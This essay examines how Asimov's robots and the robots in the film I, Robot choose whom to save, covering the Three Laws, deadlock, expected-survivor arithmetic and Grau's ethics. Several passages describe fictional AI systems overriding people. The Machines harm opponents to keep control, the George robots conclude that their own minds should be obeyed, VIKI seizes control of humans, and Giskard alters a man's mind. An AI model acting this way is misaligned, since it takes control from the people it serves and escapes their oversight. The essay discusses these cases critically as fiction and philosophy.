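# Choosing whom to save when not everyone can be saved: Asimov's robots, the film I, Robot, and machine ethics

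## The dilemma in Asimov's robot stories

A rescue conflict is a situation in which a rescuer could help any of several people but not all of them. A lifeguard faces one when two swimmers go under at opposite ends of a beach, and so does a doctor with two patients and a single ventilator. Usually the rescuer also lacks relevant facts, such as who would survive, and knows at best their probabilities. In the stories of the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), the rescuer is a robot with a built-in duty to keep all human beings from harm, with no exception for cases in which two people need help at once. The film *I, Robot* (2004), which takes its title and its robots' rules from Asimov, includes a rescue conflict in which a man has a 45 per cent chance of survival and a girl has an 11 per cent chance.

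Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines choose in accordance with moral principles. Asimov was writing for magazines, but some engineers took his rules seriously enough to ask whether they would work. Roger Clarke (1993) treated the stories as a thought experiment in design, examining what happens in awkward situations to a set of rules meant to control partly independent machines. His article, *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, appeared in two parts in the engineering magazine *Computer*, the second in January 1994, and collects most of the passages in which Asimov's robots have to choose between people.

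A story can reveal a gap in a rule that looks complete, but it cannot show what a real robot would do. Asimov had good reason to look for such gaps, since each one gave him a plot. He was pleased to find, as he later put it, "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws to provide the conflicts and uncertainties" for new stories.

### The Three Laws and the clause about inaction

The rules, in their order of priority, are these:

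1. The First Law: a robot may not "injure a human being", and it may not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. The Second Law: a robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. The Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, as long as doing so does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

Asimov credited the Three Laws of Robotics to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, and to a conversation they had on 23 December 1940. Campbell said that Asimov already had the laws in his head and only needed to state them. The First Law appears in a 1941 story, and Asimov (1942) first set out all three together in *Runaround*.

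In Asimov's stories, engineers build the Laws of Robotics into a robot's "positronic" brain, so the robot is physically incapable of knowingly breaking them. A person who cannot keep a rule can break it, feel bad and carry on, but a robot in the same position cannot. Something else has to happen, and Asimov changed his mind several times about what that was.

The order of priority resolves conflicts between the laws. If someone orders a robot to hit a bystander, the First Law overrides the Second and the robot refuses. If someone sends a robot into a dangerous place to fetch a tool, the Second Law overrides the Third and the robot goes. But the ranking doesn't help when the First Law itself requires two actions and the robot can't do both.

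It can do so because its second half, the inaction clause, makes failing to prevent harm a breach. Asimov wrote in his autobiography that he included the clause because of "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough with the lines "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". Clough was mocking people who think they have done enough if they have killed nobody.

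Suppose that Ann and Ben are both drowning and a robot can reach only one of them. If it swims to Ann, Ben comes to harm because the robot did not go to him, and the reverse is true if it swims to Ben. If it stays on the bank, both drown. Every option therefore breaches the inaction clause. The wording does not rank these breaches, since a robot that lets one person die has allowed "a human being" to come to harm, as has a robot that lets two die. On a more lenient reading, a robot that is rescuing Ann is not inactive, so Ben's death is not a breach. This reading favors a rescue over staying on the bank, but it allows the robot to save either person and does not settle which one.

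Without the First Law's inaction clause, the conflict disappears, but there would be no point in having a robot at the riverside, because it could obey the law fully while watching people drown.

Clarke illustrated deadlock within a single law with almost exactly this case, in which two people are in equal danger and a robot cannot protect one without sacrificing the other. A deadlocked robot fails to act because the reasons for two options are equally strong, or because the stronger side keeps changing. The Second Law can also produce deadlock when two people give a robot contradictory orders of equal force. Both kinds can occur in a robot that has no fault.

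### A robot that breaks and a robot that circles

In Asimov's earliest answer to the dilemma, the robot breaks down. In "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing error lets a robot called Herbie read minds. Because Herbie can perceive hurt feelings, it counts them as harm under the First Law and tells everybody what they want to hear. It falsely tells Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist who recurs in these stories, that the colleague she loves is in love with her.

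Calvin takes her revenge on Herbie with logic. Her colleagues Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in the factory, and Herbie has worked it out, but they would also be hurt to learn that a machine had solved what they could not. "You can't tell them", she says to him in a passage that Shmoop's *I, Robot "Liar!" Summary* quotes, "because that would hurt", and she adds that keeping silent hurts too. She repeats this until the robot's mind gives way. The fan encyclopaedia TV Tropes quotes her explanation: "I confronted him with the insoluble dilemma, and he broke down."

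Herbie's position differs somewhat from that of the robot on the riverbank. Both of Herbie's options hurt the same people and neither rescues anyone, so its collapse leaves Lanning and Bogert about where silence would have left them. On the riverbank, two of the three options save a life, and a robot that freezes fails to save a life it could have saved. If "Liar!" fairly depicts what happens when nobody can keep an unbreakable rule, then the rule does the most damage where a rescuer could still do some good.

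The second failure, in "Runaround", is gentler and more famous. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, without which their life support will soon fail. When Speedy does not come back, they find it running in a great circle around the selenium pool, quoting Gilbert and Sullivan and behaving as if drunk. The order to go there was casual, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, acts on Speedy rather weakly. Something near the pool is dangerous to robots, and Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law, which requires self-preservation, because Speedy was so expensive. The conflict is between these two laws and does not involve a choice between two people.

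What "Runaround" adds is a mechanism. Asimov had his engineers think of the laws as potentials in the robot's brain, which can be stronger or weaker and which normally sort out any conflict by the stronger one winning. Call the pull of the order *O* and let it stay the same everywhere. Call the push of self-preservation *S*(*r*), where *r* is the distance from the danger, and let it grow as the robot gets closer. At some distance *r*\* the two are equal:

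*S*(*r*\*) = *O*

The robot backs away when it is closer than *r*\*, because self-preservation outweighs the order, and approaches again when it is farther away, because the order outweighs self-preservation. These corrections keep it from leaving this balance by accident. The points at distance *r*\* form a circle, and Speedy runs along it. The engineers tried to drive Speedy home by putting in its path a chemical that could destroy it, but Speedy shifted to a new route where the potentials balanced again. Clarke compared this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it stands midway between two equal piles of hay.

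Powell ends the deadlock by walking out into the lethal heat until he is in real danger. The First Law outranks the other two, so Speedy comes to save him. The same method would not help a robot that could save only one of two drowning people. No law ranked above the First until 1985, and endangering a third person would only add someone else to save.

The geometry is also different, because every stroke towards Ann brings the robot closer to her and takes it further from Ben. This normally strengthens the case for saving Ann, so even a small movement towards her should break the tie. If Ben's position gets worse in the meantime, the tie can return, and the robot may turn round halfway, perhaps more than once.

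### When the robot may give up

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), Asimov loosens the inaction clause in two ways, first by removing it. At a research station on an asteroid, people work in gamma radiation for periods too short to harm them, but the radiation ruins positronic brains. Robots keep rushing in to rescue the people and destroying themselves. So the station obtains robots with only the first half of the First Law. These robots may not injure a human being but need not protect one.

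Calvin is appalled, and her objection is a good one. A robot without the inaction clause could drop a heavy weight above a man's head, knowing that it is fast enough to catch the weight in time. Because it knows this, dropping the weight does not count as injuring him. Once the weight is falling, though, nothing obliges the robot to catch it. The ban on injuring people therefore needs the inaction clause to protect them in such cases.

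The second way is to keep the clause but switch it off where rescue is hopeless. Calvin has to pick out one of the altered robots, which has hidden among 62 others that look just like it. She lets the robots understand that gamma rays between them and her would destroy any rescuer before it reached her, then puts herself in danger in front of them. The ordinary robots stay where they are. Clarke explained that if a robot knows it is powerless to prevent the harm, the First Law no longer operates and the Third Law takes over, so the robot does not sacrifice itself in vain. He also remarked that the laws do not contain this principle. It depends on the robot's skill in assessing its situation, which Asimov took for granted.

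The test works because the ordinary robots mistake the harmless infrared rays in the room for dangerous ones. The altered robot has learned on the station to tell the two apart, so it moves. The other 62 robots cannot, and they sit still in front of a woman they could have reached. A robot's release from the duty to save her depends on what it believes about its chances, even if that belief is false.

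In the riverbank case, the principle resolves the conflict only if Ben is beyond help, because Ann is then the only person left to save. If Ben has one chance in ten of being saved, the robot still has a duty towards him and the conflict remains.

Ten years later, in *The Naked Sun* (1957), Asimov had a character complain that roboticists had been misquoting the First Law. He argues that the law really means a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" would injure somebody, and may not "knowingly" allow harm. His example is a murder by two innocent robots, in which one adds a chemical to a glass of milk and the other, knowing nothing of this, serves it. The amendment sensibly covers a robot that has no idea it is causing harm. It is less helpful when a robot has partial information, as in most real emergencies, because it treats knowledge as all or nothing. A robot that gives Ben one chance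 in ten of surviving without help does not know whether he will live or die.

### Counting people

By 1950 Asimov's stories had begun to take account of how many people could be saved. In "The Evitable Conflict" four great computers, the Machines, run the world's economy and appear to be making mistakes, which hurt the careers and businesses of people who oppose the Machines. Calvin works out that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have judged that humanity needs them, so they are doing a little damage to a few people to stay in charge. In the story, a Machine cannot harm a human being "more than minimally", and can do even that "only to save a greater number".

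This sets two conditions, one on the size of the harm and one on the number of people. Together they are fairly strict, since losing a job may be a minimal harm but drowning is not. "The Tercentenary Incident" (1976) drops the first condition. A character says the First Law "is not absolute" and asks what a robot should do if harming one person would save two others, or three, or three billion. Clarke observed that the law's actual wording allows for none of this. Read strictly, the First Law does not even provide for a robot that must stop one terrorist to save a crowd.

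These two stories concern harm that a machine inflicts. "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) gives the more general reason for counting people, which is speed. Ideally, perhaps, a robot would compare people by "talent, intelligence, the general usefulness to society", but working that out would take so long that the robot would in effect be unable to act. Asimov's roboticists therefore "go by numbers", accepting a rougher answer that the robot can reach in time to help.

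The same story suggests a risk in teaching robots to judge people. The manufacturer wants robots that can tell a responsible person's orders from a fool's, so it builds two, George Nine and George Ten, that can learn to make such distinctions. They conclude that they should obey people who are fit "by mind, character, and knowledge", regardless of bodily shape, and that their own minds are the fittest.

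A robot that chooses whom to rescue by counting people can quickly pick the boat with five over the boat with one. But counting can't decide between Ann and Ben, who count as one each. They would still be tied if Ann were almost certain to live and Ben almost certain to die whatever the robot did, because counting ignores each person's chances of survival.

Some of Asimov's characters would rather keep robots away from such decisions. Clarke described doctors who help a fatally ill patient to die, with the patient's consent, so that the organs can save several other people. A robot in the room would have to protect the patient unless it could tell that the doctors' plan would do the least harm. Clarke's practical remedy, taken from *The Naked Sun*, is to keep robots out of the operating theatre, but they can't be kept away from every place where such a choice might arise, such as a riverbank.

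### Weighing harms, and an unpredictable choice

Asimov's robots weighed harms in a small way from the start. In "Robbie" (1940), the first of the stories, a robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor without slowing down and knocks the breath out of her. Strictly speaking, it has injured her, but it has saved the same child from a greater harm, and she would surely accept the lesser one to avoid it. The choice is harder when one person is harmed for another's benefit.

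*The Robots of Dawn* (1983) has the most developed account. The novel is a detective story about a robot whose mind has frozen, a condition called "roblock" or, technically, an equipotential of contradiction. Good robots are no longer supposed to freeze, so much of the conversation is about how an advanced robot avoids it. The robot compares the harm that would follow from each course of action and takes the less harmful one. The laws apply with varying force, and the robot's response varies too, even in how fast it moves. In general, harm through "an active deed" counts for more than harm "through passivity", if other things are "reasonably equal".

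The last of these rules, the preference for passive harm, does little to help the robot choose between Ann and Ben, because it would harm the one it leaves behind only by not coming. The rule matters only if saving one means doing something to the other, such as pushing Ben off the plank that Ann needs, in which case it counts against the push.

A robot that compares harms can choose between two people whenever it judges one loss to be worse than the other. If the losses are uncertain, it must also consider how likely each one is. Clarke pointed out that the probabilities in such decisions are mostly not objective quantities that a machine can measure. In these stories, the robot has to estimate them, which takes time. It might act at once to protect a person in danger, or it might first gather more facts and perhaps discover that someone else is in greater danger. Clarke called the risk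 of delaying by its colloquial name, "paralysis by analysis", and thought that techniques for valuing further information could reduce it but not remove it.

Finally, the novel deals with true ties. If two courses are "precisely equal misery-producers", the robot picks one "in a completely unpredictable way" and then follows it without question. The unpredictable choice prevents the robot from getting stuck between equal options, as Buridan's donkey did when it starved. The refusal to reconsider prevents the other kind of deadlock, in which the stronger reason keeps changing and the robot keeps reversing course, like a swimmer turning round in midstream. Clarke drew a similar lesson for designers, that a robot under such laws needs to recognise a deadlock and then either choose arbitrarily or make a small arbitrary change, such as moving a short distance in any direction, and look again.

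Asimov presented the random choice as an engineering solution that keeps the robot running. He did not address whether it is also fair to the two people, a question philosophers have debated at length. Equality here also means equality in the robot's own estimate ("according to his judgment"). Two estimates with enough decimal places will almost never match, so such a robot would seldom need to choose at random. It would go to Ann because her prospects looked slightly better, even though its estimates might be wrong by much more than the difference between them.

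Several of the answers that get a robot to act in other situations do not help it choose which of two people to save.

| Answer in the fiction | Does it choose between two people? | Does it prevent paralysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown ("Liar!", 1941) | No | No |
| Stronger potential wins ("Runaround", 1942) | Only if the two pulls differ | Not when they balance |
| No duty where rescue is futile ("Little Lost Robot", 1947) | Only if one of the two is beyond help | Yes, where nobody can be saved |
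| Minimal harm to save a greater number ("The Evitable Conflict", 1950) | No | Only where the numbers differ |
| Counting heads ("...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", 1974) | No, the count is one each | Only where the numbers differ |
| Comparing harms (*The Robots of Dawn*, 1983) | Yes, if the robot judges one loss worse | Yes, except in a tie |
| Unpredictable choice (*The Robots of Dawn*, 1983) | It picks one, with no reason for that one | Yes |

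### Stories that disagree

It would be hard to build a robot from Asimov's stories because they do not describe one consistent design. For example, Clarke found that the stories touch on how a robot should weigh a high probability of a lesser harm to one person against a low probability of a more serious harm to another. On this problem, he found them "somewhat inconsistent with each other" and with the strict wording of the First Law.

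Suppose Ann will almost certainly break an arm unless the robot helps her, while Ben, some way off, has a small chance of being killed. The First Law as written does not distinguish a broken arm from a death, or a near certainty from a small chance. It forbids the robot to allow either harm. A robot from *The Robots of Dawn* would still compare the two and act, but Asimov never supplied the scale for that comparison, so readers cannot tell from the text how many broken arms equal a death or how small Ben's risk must be before Ann comes first.

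The stories also differ on whether everyone counts the same. In "Evidence" (1946) a robot may not judge who deserves to die, and it may not harm any human being, "variety skunk or variety angel". In *The Naked Sun* a robot tells the man it is looking after: "In conflict between your safety and that of another, I must guard yours." Clarke set the two passages side by side. He noted elsewhere in the article that the laws themselves give no class of people, including robots' owners, a better claim to protection.

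That line from *The Naked Sun* is the most direct answer in these books to the question of which person to save. The robot saves the one in its charge, and it can do so immediately, without estimating anybody's chances or needing a theory of harm. But the rule doesn't settle which of two strangers to save from a river, since neither is in the robot's charge, and the person it ranks second could reasonably object that he had done nothing to deserve it.

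Clarke also drew the much broader conclusion that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea they began from, that a set of rules can reliably constrain the behaviour of robots. I think this is a stronger conclusion than fiction can support.

Asimov chose cases in which the rules go wrong because they make better stories, so the stories cannot be used to estimate how often the rules would fail. They do support the narrower claim that the First Law as written gives a robot no way to choose between two people, and that each repair adds something that is not in the law, whether a count of people, a scale of harms or a random choice.

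### The Zeroth Law

Asimov's last change to the laws was to add one that ranks above the First. Calvin had already concluded in "The Evitable Conflict" that the Machines read the First Law as if it protected humanity as a whole. Asimov made this an explicit law in *Robots and Empire* (1985). Two robots, Daneel and Giskard, discover a plot to make the Earth's surface radioactive, but the First Law prevents them from attacking the man behind it. They work out a higher rule, the Zeroth Law, which applies the First Law to humanity: a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The First Law now holds only where it does not conflict with the Zeroth.

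The Zeroth Law can break a stalemate under the lower laws, as the First Law did for Speedy when Powell walked into the heat. But it does so only when the fate of humanity depends on the outcome. Humanity will survive the loss of either Ann or Ben, so the Zeroth Law doesn't help a robot on the riverbank choose between them.

Where the law does apply, following it requires a great deal of knowledge. A roboticist in the novel objects at once that humanity is an abstraction. She says, in effect, that one can point to a person and see the injury, but no one can point to humanity. A robot later replies that it can detect the hum of mental activity from Earth's whole population, and that one might imagine the same for the Galaxy. Clarke was unimpressed, and suspected that robots that learn to reason about abstractions will also learn sophistry.

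Giskard acts on the law by tampering with the chief plotter's mind. It then lets a slower version of the plan go ahead because it predicts that people who have to leave a dying Earth will settle the Galaxy and be better for it. The prediction is correct, but Giskard cannot be certain of that when it acts. The strain of having harmed particular people for an uncertain general benefit destroys its brain. Calvin's dilemma had destroyed Herbie's in much the same way, in a story published 44 years earlier.

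One of the robots in the novel complains that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties", whereas the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke agreed that probabilities are far harder to estimate for groups than for individuals, but he thought Asimov was taking some poetic licence in pretending that harm to individuals involves no probabilities at all. Another passage in the same novel supports his point, describing it as "difficult enough, when one must choose quickly", to decide which individual may suffer the greater harm.

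## The drowning case in the film I, Robot

The film *I, Robot* takes place in 2035, in a city full of robots that almost everyone trusts. Del Spooner, a police detective, distrusts them and has a recurring nightmare about being under water. He explains the nightmare only when Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist borrowed from Asimov, realises that part of his body is artificial (Mind Matters, *I, Robot Review, Part 2*, 2024).

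Spooner was driving over a bridge when an overworked truck driver fell asleep at the wheel. The truck knocked Spooner's car and the one next to it over the barrier into the water. In the retelling on TV Tropes, the driver of the other car died on impact. His passenger, a 12-year-old girl called Sarah, had only minor injuries but could not get out, and Spooner was badly hurt. A passing robot, an older model called an NS-4, calculated that it could not save them both. Spooner shouted at it to save the girl, but it pulled him out and Sarah drowned. The robot had calculated his chance of survival at 45 per cent and hers at 11 per cent.

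When Spooner tells Calvin about the crash, he objects to how the robot used these figures, not to the figures themselves. Sarah was "somebody's baby", he says, and "11% is more than enough – a human being would have known that". In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, the philosopher Christopher Grau (2009) started from these lines to ask what morality a robot should have.

The rescue scene is original to the film. The film credits Asimov's book only with suggesting its premise, and Cinemore's *Born from the fusion of the original script for “I, Robot”* (2019) lists the rescue among the changes Akiva Goldsman made when he joined the writing late in the film's five years of development. Other parts of the film come from Asimov's stories, such as a robot that hides among identical robots and a central computer that takes control of people for their own good. Asimov never settled how a robot should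 compare one person's chances with another's, and the film supplies a method by giving each person a numerical chance of survival.

### The robot's argument

The film gives the robot's percentages but not its reasoning, which probably went something like this:

1. The robot can get only one person out in time.
2. Spooner has a 45 per cent chance of living if the robot goes to him, and Sarah has an 11 per cent chance if it goes to her.
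3. Whoever the robot leaves behind will die.
4. One person's survival counts as much as another's.
5. The robot should choose the action with the most expected survivors.

The expected number of survivors for an action is the sum of each person's probability of surviving if the robot takes that action. If the robot goes to Spooner, the sum is 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. If it goes to Sarah, the sum is 0 + 0.11 = 0.11. In a hundred such crashes, robots that went to the adult would save about 45 people, and robots that went to the child would save about 11. The five premises therefore imply that the robot should save Spooner.

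The third premise is easy to miss, and the film doesn't state it. If someone might survive without help, then part of that person's 45 or 11 per cent is not the robot's doing. What matters is the survival gain, which is a person's chance of surviving if rescued minus the chance if left alone. Write *p* for the first chance and *q* for the second. The expected survivors are then:

- if the robot goes to Spooner: *p*(Spooner) + *q*(Sarah)
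- if the robot goes to Sarah: *p*(Sarah) + *q*(Spooner)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives [*p*(Spooner) − *q*(Spooner)] − [*p*(Sarah) − *q*(Sarah)], which is his survival gain minus hers. So the robot maximises expected survivors by going to the person with the larger gain, who may not be the one with the better chance of survival.

Suppose that Spooner had a 36 per cent chance of getting out by himself and Sarah had none. Rescuing him would then raise his chance of survival by only 9 points, while rescuing her would raise hers by 11. Going to Spooner gives 0.45 expected survivors, and going to Sarah gives 0.11 + 0.36 = 0.47. The robot should therefore save Sarah, although her chance of survival if rescued is about a quarter of his. The choice switches to Sarah when Spooner's unaided chance passes 34 per cent.

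A one-in-three chance of escaping unaided looks optimistic for Spooner, who was seriously injured in a sinking car and lost an arm. He seems to have thought that he had some chance, since on TV Tropes' account he wanted the robot to leave him "to either die or find a way out himself". The same formula applies if the robot could save Sarah and then come back for Spooner. His *q* would then include the chance that he was still alive when it returned, and he would need a better than 34 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the late rescue.

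The film also leaves it unclear what the percentages measure. In the argument above, they are chances of survival with the robot's help. If they were instead chances without it, and help would have made either person safe, rescue would have raised Spooner's chance of survival by 55 percentage points and Sarah's by 89, and the robot made the wrong choice by its own standard. The first reading fits the story better, because nobody suggests that the robot miscalculated and Sarah had no prospect of getting out without help. The rest of this section uses that reading and treats the figures as correct, though a real robot's estimates might be wrong.

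### Whether 11 per cent is enough

Spooner's remark that 11 per cent is "more than enough" is true in the sense that those odds make a rescue worth attempting. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" a robot may give up on a person it cannot possibly save, but Sarah had a chance. If she had been alone in the water, a robot that left her because it had only an 11 per cent chance of saving her would have behaved terribly.

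But Spooner's 45 per cent chance of survival was also more than enough to justify a rescue attempt. He needs a further premise that gives the child priority to conclude that the robot should have tried to save her instead of him. This could be a strict rule that a child comes first whenever her chance is above some minimum, or a weighting that counts her survival for more than an adult's.

A strict rule has to set a minimum chance of saving the child, which Spooner evidently puts at or below 11 per cent. If the minimum were 1 per cent, the robot would have to leave a man it could almost certainly save for a child it would almost certainly lose. Few people would want that, and anyone who rejects it accepts that the size of the chances matters.

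Giving Sarah's survival a weight makes the disagreement easier to measure. If her survival counts *w* times as much as Spooner's, going to her is better when 0.11 × *w* is greater than 0.45, so *w* must be more than about 4.1. The required weight falls if Spooner had some chance of escaping alone. If that chance was 20 per cent, rescuing him would raise his chance of survival by 25 percentage points, and Sarah's survival would need to count only about 2.3 times as much as his.

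The obvious reason to give a child that much weight is that she has more life ahead of her. Grau considered whether Spooner was angry because the robot was bad at calculating utility. Sarah would probably have lived longer than Spooner. She might also have been happier than the grumpy detective, and more people might have grieved for her. Grau compared the choice to pot odds in poker, where a player with a poor chance of winning should still stay in the hand if the pot is large enough.

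If only years of life count, Sarah's longer future doesn't outweigh her lower chance of survival. Suppose Spooner would live 40 more years if he survived and Sarah would live 70. Trying to save him yields 0.45 × 40 = 18 expected years of life, and trying to save her yields 0.11 × 70 = 7.7. With Sarah's 70 years fixed, the choice would change only if Spooner had less than about 17 years left, as a man near retirement might. Otherwise, her other advantages would have to make up the difference. Each of her years would have to contain about 2.3 times as much happiness as each of his, counting other people's grief as well. Grau did not think the objection ridiculous, but he called it "a bit of a stretch" and doubted that it was what Spooner had in mind.

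Another argument for saving the young is based on how much life a person has already had. In health policy it is called the fair-innings argument, after a batsman's turn in cricket. On this view, everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, often put at about 70 years, and someone who has had that span has a weaker claim to scarce help than someone who has not. The philosopher John Harris discussed the idea in *The Value of Life* (1985). In its simplest form, the argument gives no reason to save Sarah over Spooner, because he has not had his 70 years either, though it would favour her over his grandmother.

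The health economist Alan Williams proposed a graded version in 1997, in which a benefit counts for more the further a person would otherwise fall short of a fair innings. The film's case can test such versions. If Spooner is 35, he would die 35 years short of 70 if he drowned, and Sarah would die 58 years short. The table applies weights based on these figures, and one much steeper weight, to the two rescues.

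| What the robot maximises | Going to Spooner | Going to Sarah | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors | 0.45 | 0.11 | Spooner |
| Expected years of life | 18 | 7.7 | Spooner |
| Expected survivors × shortfall from 70 years | 15.8 | 6.4 | Spooner |
| Expected years of life × shortfall from 70 years | 630 | 447 | Spooner |
| Expected years of life ÷ years already lived | 0.51 | 0.64 | Sarah |

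Only the last row reverses the robot's choice. It counts both how much life Sarah has to gain and how little she has had, and its weighting is very steep, so that a year of life for a one-year-old counts 35 times as much as a year for Spooner. Even so, Sarah's lead is small and would disappear if her chance of survival fell below about 9 per cent. Someone who thinks the robot should have saved her can therefore defend that view by counting, but only by giving great weight to how little life she had had.

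Spooner could reply that all this leaves out what adults owe to children. Children depend on adults, including strangers, for protection, and they have had no say in most of the risks that others expose them to. He was also a police officer, whose job involves accepting some danger so that other people don't have to. These are good reasons for him to put Sarah first. They are less clearly reasons for the robot, which must help both of them and did not have to choose between its own safety and a child's. A society could give its robots a special duty to children, and surveys find that many people want machines to spare the young, but it would still have to decide how strong the duty was. A duty that only breaks ties would not have made the robot choose Sarah, and if the duty were strong enough to outweigh a gap of 34 points, 34 more people would die in every hundred such crashes.

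### Spooner's order to leave him

The arithmetic so far leaves out what Spooner told the robot he wanted, which may be the best argument against the robot. If two people have a claim to help and one gives up that claim in favour of the other, the rescuer seems to have only one claim left to meet.

Whether there is still a conflict depends on why the robot should save people. On one view, it owes help to each person, and Spooner can give up his claim to that help. Once he has done so, the robot wrongs nobody by going to Sarah, and it would wrong her by staying with him. On another view, the robot should save people because their survival is good, and Spooner's survival is just as good after he has offered to die. A robot that maximises expected survivors follows the second view. Spooner's order does not affect its choice, because the order changes neither of the two percentages.

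Medicine mostly takes the first view for a single patient. In English and American law, an adult capable of deciding may refuse treatment even if refusing means death. Doctors check whether the patient understands what is at stake and is free from pressure. Spooner was hurt, frightened and running out of air, and he apparently did not yet know the percentages. A cautious rescuer might disregard an order given in that state. But the order was clear, he repeated it, and he has stood by it since learning the percentages. There was no time to confirm it with him, so a robot that required the standard of consent used in hospitals would in practice never let anyone give up their rescue for someone else.

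If Sarah had made the same offer and told the robot to save Spooner, most people would think that a 12-year-old has no power to give up her life for a stranger. Consent can therefore shift a rescue from an adult to a child more easily than from a child to an adult. This supports part of what Spooner believes about children without giving Sarah's life extra weight.

Asimov's First Law has no exception for a human being who agrees to come to harm, and Spooner's death would have been a harm even if he had chosen it. The robot in Clarke's hospital example faces the same problem with its consenting patient.

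Spooner's order to save Sarah falls under the Second Law, which yields to the First. If the First Law does not rank the two people, the robot will breach it whichever one it leaves. Obeying Spooner would not make the breach any worse, so the Second Law could break the tie in Sarah's favour. If the First Law ranks them by their chances of survival, it requires the robot to save Spooner, and his order has no force. The NS-4 behaves in this second way. Weighing probabilities avoids the deadlock that the First Law's bare wording would produce, but without that deadlock, Spooner's wishes cannot decide whom the robot saves.

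### Saving Calvin

Near the end of the film, Spooner gives almost the same order again. VIKI, the central computer, has turned the newer robots against people to protect humanity from itself. Spooner, Calvin and Sonny, a robot that can disregard the Three Laws, are trying to destroy VIKI with nanites (microscopic robots). Calvin is in danger of falling to her death. Sonny is about to help Spooner do this when Spooner shouts, "Save her! Save the girl!"

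Unlike the NS-4, Sonny obeys Spooner and goes to save Calvin. Spooner drops towards VIKI's core himself, slowing his fall by grabbing the cables with the artificial arm he got after the crash. He injects the nanites, and everyone on his side survives. The film thus rewards the choice that the NS-4 refused to make, but it does so by letting Calvin live without anyone else having to die.

The order is much harder to defend than the first one if it is treated as a decision under uncertainty. Suppose that a victory for VIKI would lead to 1,000 deaths and that Calvin would certainly die without Sonny. Sending Sonny to her increases the expected number of survivors only if it reduces the chance of stopping VIKI by less than 0.1 percentage points. The film gives no such figures, and the robots claim that they are trying to avoid human losses, so the number of deaths at stake might be far smaller.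 But if Spooner believes that he is saving humanity, he is taking a large risk on its behalf to save someone he has come to like.

Spooner's consent no longer justifies his choice either. In the water he offered his own life, which was arguably his to offer, but at the end of the film he risks the lives of people who have not agreed to it.

### Grau on utilitarian robots

Grau read the two scenes together and took Spooner to be offended that the robots calculate at all when somebody is dying in front of them, not that they calculate badly. He connected this to a phrase of the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man saves his wife because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to do so in such situations, he has had "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

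Williams was attacking moral theories that require strict impartiality, above all utilitarianism, which judges an act by whether it produces the greatest total happiness. According to what Grau called the integrity objection, people's projects and attachments make them who they are, and they would give up too much of themselves if they had to set these aside whenever doing so would increase total happiness. Grau also drew on Susan Wolf's essay "Moral Saints", in which she argued that a person wholly devoted to morality would hardly have a life of her own.

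The objection fits the order to save Calvin better than it fits the crash. Spooner cares about Calvin, so his plea to save her resembles the husband's choice, although Sonny has to act on it. Sarah was a stranger to Spooner and to the NS-4, so the robot had no attachment to her. The reason "because she is a child" would apply to any child, so it has to be weighed against other general reasons, including the chances of success.

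Grau then argued that the integrity objection has little force against machines. A robot's designers largely decide whether it has projects and commitments. If it has none, impartial morality does not require it to sacrifice anything. He thought this might be a reason to withhold certain human traits from robots, since it could be wrong to give a machine a self with projects and commitments and then make it suppress that self for the general good. He allowed that some robots might develop in ways their makers did not predict.

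This holds robots to a stricter standard than people in one respect. We readily forgive a human rescuer who lunges for the child without thinking, partly because we would worry about someone who felt no urge to do so. We can't excuse a robot on those grounds if it has no attachments. Its designers also have months to consider a choice that a human rescuer must make in seconds. If they decide that the robot should go to the child despite her poorer chances, they need to be able to explain why.

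Grau still opposed robots acting as utilitarians towards people, because of a second objection that concerns the people affected and applies whatever the robot is like inside. John Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it lets one person's gain make up for another's suffering. Grau's example was a doctor who kills one healthy, lonely patient and uses the organs to save five. The patient has a right not to be treated like this, whether the surgeon is a human being or a machine. Grau therefore thought Spooner was right to reject utilitarian robots, although perhaps for the wrong reasons. He was more willing to accept utilitarianism among robots themselves, provided they have no individual identity, and made an exception for a robot like Sonny that seems to have one.

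This second objection is strong against VIKI and the doctor, but it does not obviously apply to the NS-4. The robot did not use Sarah to save Spooner, who would have had the same chance if she had never been in the water. Robotics Through Science Fiction (2018) compared the rescue with the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Someone who diverts a trolley onto a person does something to that person, whereas the NS-4 only failed to reach Sarah.

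The robot's choice also does not depend on adding up benefits across people, the step Rawls objected to. Someone who rejects this adding could still compare Spooner's claim with Sarah's and find that rescue would give him a 45 per cent chance of living and her an 11 per cent chance. If the stronger claim takes priority, the robot should go to Spooner. One could object that someone with a smaller chance of living still deserves some chance of rescue, but rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to show that the robot was wrong.

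### How medical triage differs

Emergency medicine has long faced similar choices and has written rules for them. Triage is the practice of sorting patients when there are too few staff, beds or machines to treat everyone at once. Like the robot, triage staff consider who is likely to benefit, and sometimes pass over a patient who might have lived.

START, a method that American ambulance crews use after accidents with many casualties, takes less than a minute per patient. The responder first asks everyone who can walk to move to one side and tags them as minor cases. If a remaining patient is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. If the patient still doesn't breathe, the responder tags them as dead or beyond help and moves on. Patients who are breathing very fast, have poor circulation or cannot follow simple commands need immediate treatment, and the others can wait.

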